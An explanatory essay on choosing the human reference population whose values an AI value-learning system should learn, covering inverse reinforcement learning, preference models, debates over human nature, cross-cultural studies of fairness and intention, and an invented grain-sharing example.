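# Choosing whose values an AI system should learn

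## What it means to choose whose values a machine learns

In value learning, engineers build an AI system that infers what humans value from evidence such as choices, ratings or texts, instead of giving it a fixed goal. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) divides the task into two stages, first learning human values and then acting in accordance with them. Engineers take this approach because goals are often hard to write down. Chess is an easy case, since a programmer can score a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods for inferring what people want from what they do, contrasts chess with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where it is far from obvious what a programmer should reward.

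An AI system's human reference baseline is the group of people, or the general description of people, whose values it should learn. People disagree about a great deal, so the choice of baseline can change what the system learns. A system that learns about family duty from students in Copenhagen may well learn different values from one that learns from farmers in Punjab, even if their code is identical.

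Value learning is easy to describe without saying whose values the machine should learn. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed three principles for AI systems that learn human values, which Sarma and Hay (2016) list in *Mammalian Value Systems*. The machine's only purpose must be to maximise the realisation of human values. It must start out uncertain about what those values are, and may never become fully certain. It must also be able to learn about them by observing human choices. The uncertainty is a safeguard, because a machine that keeps revising its picture of human values is less dangerous than one that pursues a slightly wrong goal with full confidence. But the principles don't specify which humans the machine should observe, or what it should do when two of them want opposite things. Sarma and Hay raise this problem themselves, and add that a learner needs some rough assumptions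 about human values before it observes anyone. They would take these assumptions from the emotional systems that humans share with other mammals.

### Inferring values from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. The system then finds by trial and error the behaviour that earns the most reward over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system starts from a record of somebody's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

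Rawat and Rust describe the framework that most of this work shares. At each moment, a person in state s takes an action a, which brings a reward r(s, a) and leads to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The person acts to maximize the expected total of discounted rewards. An observer who sees only the states and actions has to recover r.

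One common method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, infers what people value from their choices. To learn what drivers value in a route, for example, a researcher lists features that might matter, such as minutes, distance and hills, and the algorithm assigns each an initial weight. It predicts the routes a driver with those weights would tend to take, allowing for some randomness, and compares the total minutes, distance and climbing with those from real trips. If real drivers climb less than predicted, the algorithm increases the penalty for hills and repeats the process until the totals match. Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied the idea to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths they had held back for testing. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward function with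 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

### Inferring values from comparisons

In preference learning, the other usual form of value learning, people state their preferences directly. In the experiments for *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched two short clips of a system's behaviour and said which was better. The person could also call the clips equally good. If the person said they could not compare the clips, the researchers left the pair out of the data.

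Answers like these are only a pile of verdicts on pairs. To turn them into a target, researchers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives every option a score and assumes that the gap between two scores fixes how often people will choose one option over the other. If option A has score a and option B has score b, then

P(A chosen over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

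If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person chooses A over B is 50%. It is about 73% if A is ahead by 1, and about 88% if A is ahead by 2. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

Only the gap a − b appears in the formula, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. A score of 7 is therefore not an absolute amount of value, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a model's raw scores as utilities. It matters more for the choice of baseline that fitting one set of scores to everyone's answers makes a standing disagreement between people look the same as indecision within one person. Suppose 80 of 100 raters firmly prefer A and the other 20 just as firmly prefer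 B. The fitted scores put A ahead by about 1.39. The gap would be the same if all 100 raters wavered, each choosing A four times in five.

Developers use preference learning to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, which scores answers. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that score well. These steps are now one part of a longer training process. The people who supply the comparisons become the reference population, the set of people whose values count as evidence, whether or not anybody chose them for that purpose.

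### Why data alone cannot settle the target

More data would seem to be the natural cure for any uncertainty about what people value. It helps with some kinds. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including a useless one: as *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, a reward of zero for everything explains whatever anyone does, because no action is then worse than any other. Rawat and Rust describe a less trivial family of rivals. Take any function h that gives each state a number, and replace the true reward by

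r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

where the sum runs over the possible next states. The new reward pays a bonus for reaching a state and takes it back on leaving, so the person's best behaviour stays the same. Change how the world responds to actions, though, and r and r′ can recommend different things. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, by watching the same person in two environments that work differently enough. That proof assumes a person who acts rationally, in the sense the model gives to the word.

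Inferring people's values from their behaviour is even harder because people are not reliably rational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, splits a person into two parts. The reward function, R, represents what the person values. The planner, p, turns those values into behaviour and contains all of the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π, and a pair (p, R) is a possible explanation whenever p(R) = π. The paper's first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π meets the condition.

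A family might keep a fifth of its spare grain every year and give the rest to a common store because it values sharing and acts sensibly on that value. It might also care about nothing and follow custom, or hate sharing but plan so badly that it always does the opposite of what it wants. All three explanations predict the same behavior at every harvest, so observing more harvests can't show which one is right.

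Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations, which scientists use to dismiss silly accounts, fails to rule out accounts like the third one. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and the silly accounts score very well by that measure. "The family wants exactly what it does" needs hardly any information beyond a description of what the family does. Turning the sensible account into its mirror image, in which the family wants the reverse and plans in reverse, takes two minus signs. A sensible account of a real person is long because it has to record how each bias works and how strong it is. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number (in one experiment, digits from people's social security numbers) shifts what people will pay for goods, and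 seems to do so more for chocolate than for wine.

In other fields this would be harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post on the same result, points out that when two theories make identical predictions, anyone who only wants predictions can use either. But the choice matters for a system that acts on somebody's behalf, because it would fill the common store under one account of the family and empty it under the other. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, some reward function that fits all the observations makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

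The result depends on a "reasonable" choice of programming language, and the claim that sensible accounts are never among the simplest is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. They also say the result is no reason for despair. Route planning works well enough with the assumption that drivers mostly know what they are doing. The result rules out a system that learns values from behaviour with no such assumption built in. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative, because they encode beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone cannot supply them. Preference learning also relies on such assumptions. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people tend to choose what they value more, and the 2017 experiments with clips added an allowance for raters who make mistakes at a constant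 rate, however obvious the answer.

Choosing a baseline raises the awkward question of where the normative assumptions come from. People's judgements about who is being irrational differ between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A designer who decides that some choice is a mistake therefore relies on somebody's idea of good sense before the system has learned from anyone.

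### Three decisions

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Seth Baum, 2020) separates the instruction to "learn human values" into three decisions: whose values count (standing), what counts as evidence of those values (measurement), and how the system combines them (aggregation).

Standing is the choice of whose values a system learns from. Baum's example is a driverless car that learns its driving style from its passengers. Passengers benefit from speed, while almost everyone else benefits from lower energy use, and one study he cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how engineers programmed the vehicle. If the car learns only from its passengers, no one outside it has standing. Children and future generations are harder cases. Future generations cannot answer a survey. Elections routinely exclude children, but about a quarter of all living people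 are under 15, and leaving them out could skew what a system learns, since the young differ from the old on some moral questions.

Measurement is the question of what evidence to use for a person's values. A designer might use what people do, what they say, what they write, or which of two clips they choose, and these can suggest different values for the same person. Sotala describes a task in which children see one tray with five treats and another with two, and receive the treats from the tray they do not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the larger pile even though they understand the rule. Taken literally, their choices show a preference for fewer treats. A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to want it, but the choice to take it shows only the first desire. Behaviour is ambiguous even when nobody makes a mistake, because, as *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to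 Human Values* (2025) observes, a single act may express several values at once. A family that fills the common store may be generous, afraid of its neighbours, or both.

Combining many people's values into one target requires an aggregation rule, such as an average, a median or a vote. Choosing this rule is the easiest decision to make by accident. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, observe that attempts to align AI with human values tend to combine different people's views implicitly or indirectly. Fitting one set of Bradley-Terry scores to everybody's answers does this, since it weights people by how many comparisons they happened to make. Loose definitions add to the problem. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 articles and found that they defined value alignment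 in diverse and often shallow ways, if they defined it at all.

Seth Baum argues that an AI system cannot make all three decisions itself, because it can only consult people about whom to consult if someone has already told it where to begin. Democracies face the same regress over who gets to vote on who gets to vote. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), which seeks principles for AI that people could accept as fair, follows Baum in saying that procedures for combining individual views seem unable to settle who has standing or how to measure and aggregate what they think. The designers therefore make these decisions, even when they pick a default without noticing.

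### The grain example

In a small invented example, we can change one of these decisions while keeping the others fixed. Four societies produce more food than they need. Each has a rule for how much of the surplus a family may keep, and the rest goes to a common store. Everyone within a society agrees with its rule. The four societies have 100 million people in total.

| Family keeps | Common store receives | People |
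|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 60 million |
| 40% | 60% | 25 million |
| 60% | 40% | 10 million |
| 90% | 10% | 5 million |

Now suppose a system has to adopt one rule for all of them. The same facts about what people value can produce different rules, depending on how the designer combines them. The average share for the family is 32.5% if every person counts equally and 52.5% if every society does. The median person, the one in the middle when all 100 million are ranked by the share they favour, favours 20%, because the first society holds more than half the people. A designer who averages only the two extreme societies gets 55%.

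All four societies agree only that the family and the group should both get something. This principle would stop a system from seizing the whole harvest or abolishing the store, but it does not determine how much each should get.

The other two decisions also change the answer. Leaving the largest society out of the reference population, perhaps because nobody has translated the survey into its language, raises the average per person from 32.5% to 51.25%. With every society included, the choice of evidence still matters. If families in the largest society say they should keep 20% but actually keep 35%, a system that learns from their granaries rather than their statements will produce an average of 41.5%.

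Preference learning has the same problem, because changing only the mix of raters can reverse how it ranks two options. Suppose raters from the four societies compare "keep 20%" with "keep 40%", and each picks whichever is closer to their own society's rule. If the number of raters from each society is proportional to its population, 60 in 100 choose "keep 20%", and its Bradley-Terry score is 0.41 higher. If each society has the same number of raters, three quarters choose "keep 40%", and its score is 1.10 higher.

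Any fixed rule also gives people a reason to try to change its inputs. Under the average per person, every extra million people in the 90% society raises the target. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum considers attempts to change the make-up of society itself, through fertility policy or even genocide.

A designer could choose among several baselines. One is the cultural extremes, the societies whose recorded values differ most from one another, in the hope that whatever covers them also covers everyone in between. Another is a list of human universals, traits found in every known society, which would give a baseline that belongs to no single culture. A baseline in evolved psychology would use dispositions that the whole species shares, including those that produce different values in different circumstances. A representative sample, a group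 whose make-up matches that of a stated population, would reflect living people as they are, in their actual proportions. The designer could also learn a separate baseline for each community, which in the grain example would keep all four rules. Some proposals would have the system learn idealised values, the ones people would hold if they knew more and had reflected longer. If reflection led everyone to the same values, the choice of starting group would matter much less.

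## What a claim about human nature would have to say

Anyone who proposes that a machine should learn "human values", without saying whose, assumes that people value some things simply because they are human. This is a claim about human nature. Philosophers of biology have argued for about forty years over whether human nature exists, partly because the term covers several different ideas.

One idea is that human nature is an essence, a set of properties that every human has and that makes them human. Gold has such an essence. Every gold atom has 79 protons, any atom with 79 protons is gold, and that structure explains why gold looks yellow. If some values belonged to a human essence, a machine could learn them from anyone.

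A weaker claim about human nature is that most humans have a certain trait because of evolution, such as walking on two legs. Some people can't walk and are no less human, so an AI system that learned from only one person might learn from an exception. It would need to study enough people to find out what is typical.

A conditional universal is a disposition that everyone shares but that produces different values in different circumstances. People with the same disposition can therefore want opposite things, and a machine that recorded only what they want would miss the disposition they share.

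### Hull's argument against an essence

In "On Human Nature" (1986), the philosopher David Hull argued that evolutionary biology leaves no room for a human essence. Since Darwin, biologists have come to see species as branches on a family tree, and an animal belongs to a species because of its ancestry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* entry explains that this makes species unlike chemical elements. An atom of gold is gold wherever and however it formed, but a creature on a distant planet that looked, talked and thought exactly like a person would not belong to *Homo sapiens* unless it shared our ancestors.

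Ramsey, in *Human Nature in a Post-Essentialist World*, sums up Hull's reasoning in steps roughly like these:

1. A human nature would have to be a set of internal traits that all humans have, that no other creature has, and that makes its owners human.
2. What makes a creature human is its place in a line of descent, whatever its traits.
3. Humans therefore have no nature.

Hull also thought it unlikely that all humans, and only humans, share any interesting trait even by accident. Some people lack legs, or never acquire language. Such variation is normal, because a species without it could not evolve, and mutation keeps producing more. If everyone alive today happened to share some distinctive trait, their descendants might lose it and would still be human. Genes are no more uniform, since different networks of genes can produce the same feature in different people.

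Hull also rejected a looser kind of essence, on which a creature is human if it has enough of the traits on some list. Biologists who had tried to sort organisms by overall similarity found indefinitely many ways to divide them into species. Hull's view of species is now close to a consensus, although Devitt (2023) still argues that species have partly intrinsic essences.

Hull's argument concerns what makes somebody human, not how alike humans are. His conclusion would hold even if every parent on Earth loved their children, because a parent who stopped loving them would still be human. But it does mean that a designer cannot infer that everyone must hold some value just because everyone is human. Somebody has to study people to find out whether they all hold it.

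### Machery's reply and its critics

In *A Plea for Human Nature*, Machery (2008) accepts Hull's case against essences but denies that a nature has to be an essence. On his "nomological" account, human nature consists of the properties that humans tend to have because of how their species evolved. His examples include walking on two legs, the capacity to speak, fear at unexpected noises and care of children by both parents. None of these properties is what makes someone human. A person with damage to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, may not startle at a noise but is still human, and many other animals do startle. Human nature in this sense can also change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Machery's example of dark skin, which would have stopped being part of human nature some 7,000 years ago if skin colour began to vary then.

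This answers Hull, but it requires that a trait be common to most humans and that they have it because of evolution. Critics have attacked both conditions.

Requiring that most humans have the trait excludes a lot from human nature, including, as Ramsey points out, lactation and menopause. Ramsey also cites the anthropologist Clifford Geertz for the view that a trait need not be universal to reveal something about people. The philosopher Tim Lewens called the restriction arbitrary. Machery (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Human Nature*, replied that the alternatives are worse. If traits found in only one sex count, it is hard to see why traits of one regional population, or even of a single family, should not. Human nature would then include nearly everything. Machery would instead assign menopause to the nature of human females.

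In the grain example, 60 million of the 100 million people think a family should keep 20% of the surplus. That view passes the 2008 test, which asks for a trait that most humans share. It fails the 2012 wording, which asks for traits that most human beings share "across most cultures", because three of the four societies reject it. So a designer who appeals to human nature still has to choose between counting people and counting societies. Donald Brown's list of human universals uses a still stricter test, which excludes any trait that even one known society lacks.

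The requirement that evolution explain the trait has caused more problems. Machery excludes the belief that water is wet from human nature, though nearly everyone holds it, because people learn it from experience. One objection is that nobody could learn it without a sense of touch, which evolved, so evolution helps cause this belief, as it does every other common trait. Machery answers that a trait must have its own evolutionary history, as a modification of something older. Human shame probably qualifies, since it seems to descend from an emotion in the common ancestors of humans and the great apes. Knowledge of the rules of football doesn't qualify, because its history is cultural and Machery counts only biological evolution.

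Ramsey doubts that anyone can sort traits this way, since every trait depends on both inheritance and surroundings. This is a little unfair to Machery, who allows that learning may help a trait to develop and excludes only traits that come entirely from learning or culture. But the objection does apply to moral values, most of which plausibly depend on both inheritance and learning. Lewens (2024), in *Matteo Mameli’s Why Human Nature Matters*, describes a compromise by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who lets some kinds of learning from others contribute to human nature. It is also unclear why an engineer should care about the distinction. If people everywhere hate being cheated, whether they inherited or learned this seems to matter little for the design of a machine that serves them.

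### One disposition, four shares

Ramsey would stop sorting traits into natural and unnatural ones. Instead of saying that it is natural to do C, he says that it is natural for people in circumstance A to do C. Take phenylketonuria, a neurological disease. Few people develop it, but it is natural for people who lack a certain enzyme and consume phenylalanine to do so. He describes each pattern of this kind with two numbers. Pervasiveness, p, is the proportion of possible human lives in which the circumstance occurs. Robustness, r, is the proportion of those lives in which the result also occurs:

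p = P(A), r = P(C | A)

Phenylketonuria has a tiny p and a high r, while the link between drinking alcohol and cancer of the oesophagus has a high p and a low r. Ramsey includes weak patterns as well as strong ones, so a conditional universal, in which anybody put in the circumstance would respond in the same way, is a special case.

The four societies in the grain example look like a clear case of disagreement. But suppose that they also differ in how often their harvests fail:

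| Failed harvests in 20 years | Family keeps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 8 | 90% |

One rule now produces all four shares. A family keeps 10% of the surplus, plus another 10% for every harvest that fails in twenty years, so families keep more where food is scarcer. The four societies may therefore share a single value that they apply in different climates, even though their values look different in the right-hand column alone.

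The two readings have different consequences for a machine. If everyone holds the scarcity rule, the average share per person, 32.5%, is a mistake, because it suits a place where 2.25 harvests fail in twenty years, and none of the four societies has that failure rate. The readings also imply different shares when conditions change. Suppose the machine builds canals that cut failures to one in twenty years everywhere. Under the scarcity rule every family should now keep 20%, but if the last society simply values its own custom, its families should go on keeping 90%.

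### Telling agreement from variation

The neat fit in the table is weak evidence. Four societies can be ranked in 24 orders, so a circumstance that has nothing to do with sharing has a 1 in 12 chance of putting them in exactly the same order as their shares do, or the reverse. A researcher who tries a dozen unrelated circumstances, such as rainfall, herd size and distance from the sea, has about a 65% chance of finding at least one that fits.

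Watching one society as its harvests change would be a better test. If harvests that used to fail once in twenty years begin to fail five times, the scarcity rule predicts that families will raise their share from 20% to 60%. If families only follow inherited custom, they will stay near 20%. A rise to 30% would be a quarter of the predicted change and would suggest that both custom and scarcity play a part.

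The speed of the change also matters, because customs can come to match the harvests without any shared disposition. Societies that kept too little in harsh places may have died out or copied neighbours who kept more. That would produce the same table, but probably over generations, whereas families who respond directly to scarcity could adjust within a few harvests. Researchers could also compare societies with similar harvests and unrelated histories, which should keep similar shares if the rule is universal. Migrants are a less useful test because they may copy their new neighbours.

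An experiment would separate scarcity from everything else that varies between societies. Researchers could recruit people from all four, assign each person at random to a game with plentiful or scarce food, and see how much they keep. Ramsey notes that control groups show whether a circumstance causes the result that accompanies it. If scarcity increased the amount people kept by a similar degree in all four groups, that would favour the shared rule. An increase in only one group would count heavily against it, although people may treat tokens in a game differently from stored grain.

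A conditional universal can still be trivial, because with enough detail in the condition, any disagreement can be redescribed as agreement. "People keep whatever share their parents taught them to keep" is also a disposition that everyone might have, but it would fit any other table as well as it fits this one. Similarly, people learn to speak the language they grow up hearing, but nobody concludes from this that they all speak the same language. Ramsey concedes that one can usually make a pattern more robust by adding detail to the circumstance, though the circumstance then becomes rarer.

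The scarcity rule is more interesting than the rule about parents because a family could give scarcity as a reason. Families with good harvests could accept that reason and still keep only 20%. A designer who wants to claim deep agreement should therefore ask people in each society whether they endorse the rule, and also check that they follow it.

Evolutionary psychologists expect to find many shared dispositions. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides claim that nearly everyone has the same psychological architecture despite the variety of human behaviour, partly because complex adaptations should be common to the whole species. Critics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reply that selection need not give every member of a group the same structures and that human psychology has probably kept evolving since the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. This dispute is a reason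 to test separately whether each disposition is shared.

### From what is common to what is good

Suppose the evidence comes in and some value, T, really does belong to human nature. The argument that a machine should learn it would go like this:

1. Most humans value T because of how their species evolved.
2. Whatever most humans value for that reason belongs to human nature.
3. Whatever belongs to human nature is good for humans to value.
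4. A machine should learn what is good for humans to value.
5. Therefore a machine should learn T.

Psychologists can investigate whether most humans value T, and if they do, Machery's definition places T in human nature. The claim about what a machine should learn is a view about the purpose of value learning. Nothing in biology shows that a trait is good because it belongs to human nature. Machery gives outgroup bias, the tendency to treat outsiders less favourably, as an example of a trait that might belong to human nature. Even if it is common and evolved, most people would not want a powerful machine to learn it. Machery says that his notion of human nature "is not normative" and that there is nothing wrong with lacking the traits it covers.

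Conditional universals need the same extra premise. One of Ramsey's examples of a pattern in human lives is that adults who were abused as children tend to be aggressive towards their own children. Even if that held without exception, it would not be a reason to teach a machine to approve of the aggression, though it would be a reason to protect children.

Aristotle offered a premise that would fill the gap. He argued that if a thing has a characteristic function, a good thing of that kind performs it well, as a good eye sees well. He took the human function to be reasoning, so a good human life is one of reasoning well. This argument runs into Hull's problem, because it assumes a fully developed form that every human is meant to reach, and evolutionary biology has no such form. Several modern philosophers have tried to rescue the argument. Philippa Foot held that calling a person morally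 good is the same sort of judgement as calling a plant a healthy specimen. Martha Nussbaum instead uses ethical judgement to decide which capacities count as fully human. Her version avoids the conflict with biology, but a machine could not get its values from human nature defined this way, because someone has to supply the values needed to define it.

Nussbaum's approach also affects whose values count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she sets a threshold of capacities below which a child of human parents does not live a human life at all, and gives the example of anencephalic children, who are born without most of the brain. A baseline built on typical human traits raises the same question of whether people who lack those traits count. Hull thought it was a mistake to base human rights on sameness, and asked why people must be essentially alike to have rights. Lewens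 has a similar doubt about the philosopher Marco Nathan's argument that the pursuit of racial and gender equality needs some notion of shared humanity, and suggests that it may be better to look for the foundation of social justice elsewhere.

A designer could drop the claim that common values are good and say that people are entitled to have a machine respect what they value. Many people who speak of "human values" probably mean something like this. But the entitlement covers rare values as well as common ones, and a love of football as well as a fear of loud noises, so the argument no longer depends on human nature.

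People could still object to a machine that acted only on common values, so fairness may not give those values a special place. Machery's account requires only that most humans hold a value, so some people may not share it. People can also share a value and still object to its results. For example, two groups that each put their own members first have the same bias, which sets them against each other.

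Facts about human nature can still inform a decision about values without settling it. According to Lewens, the philosopher Matteo Mameli suggests that the idea of human nature works as a "channel of communication" between what researchers learn about people and what people hope to achieve. If the scarcity rule is real, a designer can predict that the canals will lower the share that families in the last society want to keep. That prediction does not settle whether to build the canals, which depends on what is good for those families.

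## Learning from the most different cultures

If designers cannot assume that everyone shares values, they could start with the disagreements. Anthropologists have described households in which brothers share a wife, priests who cut the hearts out of captives, and hunters who do not eat the animals they kill. A system that could handle values this different might be able to handle anyone's. In the grain example, the two most different societies are the one whose families keep 20% of the surplus and the one whose families keep 90%.

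The most different cultures could be useful in three ways. They can refute claims about what everyone values, since a trait is not universal if even one society lacks it. Engineers could use them to test whether a learning system can represent every recorded set of values. Designers could also use them to set the bounds of a compromise, choosing a target that leaves no society too far from what it wants. Only in this last use do these cultures help determine the target, so it needs the most reliable evidence about them.

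Clifford Geertz made the classic case for studying unusual cultures in a 1966 essay, "The Impact of the Concept of Culture on the Concept of Man". He thought anthropologists would find only empty categories if they looked for human nature in what all cultures shared, as they often did then. Every society may have a religion, but "religion" has to cover both the Aztecs, who offered human hearts to their gods, and the Zuni of New Mexico, who danced for rain. We can infer almost nothing about either people from a definition loose enough to fit both. Geertz thought we learn more from details such as Himalayan marriage customs than from the fact that marriage exists everywhere.

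Geertz also believed that people are born unfinished and that a particular culture completes them. A child who could have lived a thousand kinds of life ends up living one. If he was right, someone who studies a single culture sees only a small part of what people can come to value. This is a good reason to study unusual cultures before building a machine that learns from people, but not to have the machine give an odd custom more weight than a common one. Geertz wanted to understand people, and a full account of what they can value includes many things that nobody should promote.

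### Fairness in fifteen societies

For a long time, researchers made claims about human beings in general after testing mostly people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan called these societies WEIRD in their 2010 paper *The weirdest people in the world?* The paper cited a survey of leading psychology journals in which 96% of participants came from Western industrialised countries, home to about 12% of the world's population. It also argued that these participants are often unusual by global standards, so psychologists may have treated a cultural extreme as typical.

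Henrich had found an early sign of this in 1996, when he ran the ultimatum game among the Machiguenga, who farm forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. In this game one player, the proposer, receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another, the responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and otherwise neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

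In the ultimatum game, students usually offer half, their offers average 40 to 45%, and responders refuse an offer of 20% about half the time. Similar results from student groups in several countries had suggested that a preference for fair division might be universal. But the Machiguenga offered only 26% on average, and they refused just one offer, although more than three quarters of the offers were below 30%.

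To find out whether this was a fluke, twelve field researchers took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, report the results for 564 pairs of anonymous players, who competed for at least a day's wages. Seven of the societies show the range:

| Society | Pairs | Average offer | Offers refused |
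|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 19 | 57% | not comparable |
| Aché, Paraguay | 51 | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 25 | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 70 | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 55 | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 21 | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | 15 | 25% | 0 of 14 |

(In Lamalera the researcher showed responders invented offers instead of the real ones.)

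People were not simply selfish in any of the societies studied. Responders in about half the societies accepted nearly every offer, as a purely selfish player would, but proposers did not commonly offer the minimum in any society. The results also show that the students' habit of offering half and punishing anyone who offers much less is not universal.

Everyday economic life explained a substantial part of the variation. People made higher offers in societies that relied more on markets and in those where families gained more by working together. A player's own age, sex and wealth explained little. A later project, whose findings UC Santa Barbara announced in 2010, tested 2,100 people in 15 societies. It found that people in small communities without markets or a world religion showed relatively little concern for fairness towards strangers. Henrich argued that such communities have rules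 for many kinds of dealings but often none for money and an anonymous partner. A low offer may therefore come from someone who has no custom to follow, and an AI system that interpreted it as indifference to fairness would learn the wrong value.

In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke (2023) looked for the same link in a catalogue of folk tales from 943 pre-industrial groups, counting concepts such as trade, trust and justice. Where tales mention trade and money more often, they also tend to mention "universalist" values such as justice and tolerance more often, relative to group values such as family and obedience. A group one standard deviation higher on the market index was about 0.4 standard deviations higher on universalism.

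The link is weak. The partial correlation is 0.22, so markets account for about 5% of the variation left after Enke's statistical controls. The counts also ignore context, so a tale that mocks sharing is treated the same as one that praises it. Enke used distance from old trade routes and the ecological variety of a group's homeland to argue that markets caused part of the difference. It is plausible that both affected how much a group traded and that neither depended on the group's morals.

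If markets change what people value, two societies at opposite extremes may differ mainly in their circumstances, as they would under the scarcity rule. A target based on their current values would go out of date as remote societies joined larger markets.

### Accidents and intentions

Psychologists have often assumed that everyone thinks harming someone on purpose is worse than doing it by accident. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested this assumption in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, with 322 people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones. Participants heard short stories about someone who hit another person, poisoned a village well, took a stranger's bag or broke a food taboo. The researchers varied whether the character acted deliberately or by accident, and whether he had a motive. Participants then rated how bad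 the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the character's reputation.

Across all ten societies, the odds of an act being judged one point more harshly on a five-point scale were about five times higher if it was deliberate or motivated. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and in Storozhnitsa, a Ukrainian village. It was not significant overall among the Himba of Namibia or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. Intent multiplied the odds by 20 for theft but by only 1.5 for breaking a food taboo.

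A second set of stories covered possible excuses for hitting someone. People in every society excused a man who hit an attacker in self-defence, or who hit somebody to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes about the facts were strong excuses in Los Angeles but no excuse on Yasawa. No society accepted sincerely different moral beliefs as an excuse. The claim that intentions matter to most moral judgements everywhere therefore looks false, but the results are consistent with the weaker claim that people everywhere take some account of a person's reasons.

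The case against the stronger claim relies heavily on the results from Yasawa, and the anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that they mean what they seem to. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, Sperber (2016) points out that words such as "bad person" and "punish" may not mean the same thing in different languages. The islanders also gave similarly mild judgments of every act in the first set of stories, perhaps because they thought that pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer. Clark Barrett conceded in reply that differences in interpretation might explain some or even all of the variation.

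Still, the islanders treated self-defence differently from an ordinary assault, so they were not simply pointing to the middle every time. Anthropologists have also reported customs in the Pacific that discourage people from speculating about what others are thinking. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* describes a later experiment in which indigenous Yasawans judged accidental harm more harshly than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did. When the experimenters prompted people to focus on a character's thoughts, the Yasawans' answers changed the most. They may be able to weigh intentions but less inclined to do so unprompted. The difference is probably real, though nobody knows how large it is.

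### Testing what a learner can represent

A system can only learn values that it treats as possible. This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(rule | evidence) = P(evidence | rule) × P(rule) / P(evidence)

P(rule) is the probability the learner assigns to a rule before seeing any evidence. If P(rule) is zero, the rule's probability will remain zero whatever evidence the learner sees.

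Suppose an engineer who knows only the first three grain societies builds a learner that assigns a probability of one third each to the rules "keep 20%", "keep 40%" and "keep 60%", and zero to any rule above 60%. The learner is then used in the last society, where every family it observes keeps exactly 90%. It assumes that families vary around their society's rule with a standard deviation of 15 points. It assigns the 60% rule a probability of 97% after one family and 99.9% after two. Each further family raises that probability, even though nobody there follows the rule, because the 60% rule fits the data better than the other two.

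A tiny initial probability would have been enough to prevent this. If the learner starts by giving the 90% rule one chance in a thousand and splits the rest equally, the rule overtakes its rivals after three families and exceeds 98% probability after five. Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should start out uncertain about human values works as a safeguard only if the machines give some initial probability to the values people really have.

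Real systems rarely contain an explicit zero, but their structure can have the same effect. Preference learning that gives each answer one score for everybody cannot represent two societies that rank the same answers in opposite orders. More data from either society only shifts the shared scores.

Engineers could use cultural extremes to catch failures like these before anyone relies on the system. They would give it records from each extreme society and check whether it can recover that society's values. A mistaken record does little harm here, because the worst result is a system that can represent values nobody holds. But a system that passes may still fail on the societies in between. For example, a system that considered only 20% and 90% would pass but could never learn 40%.

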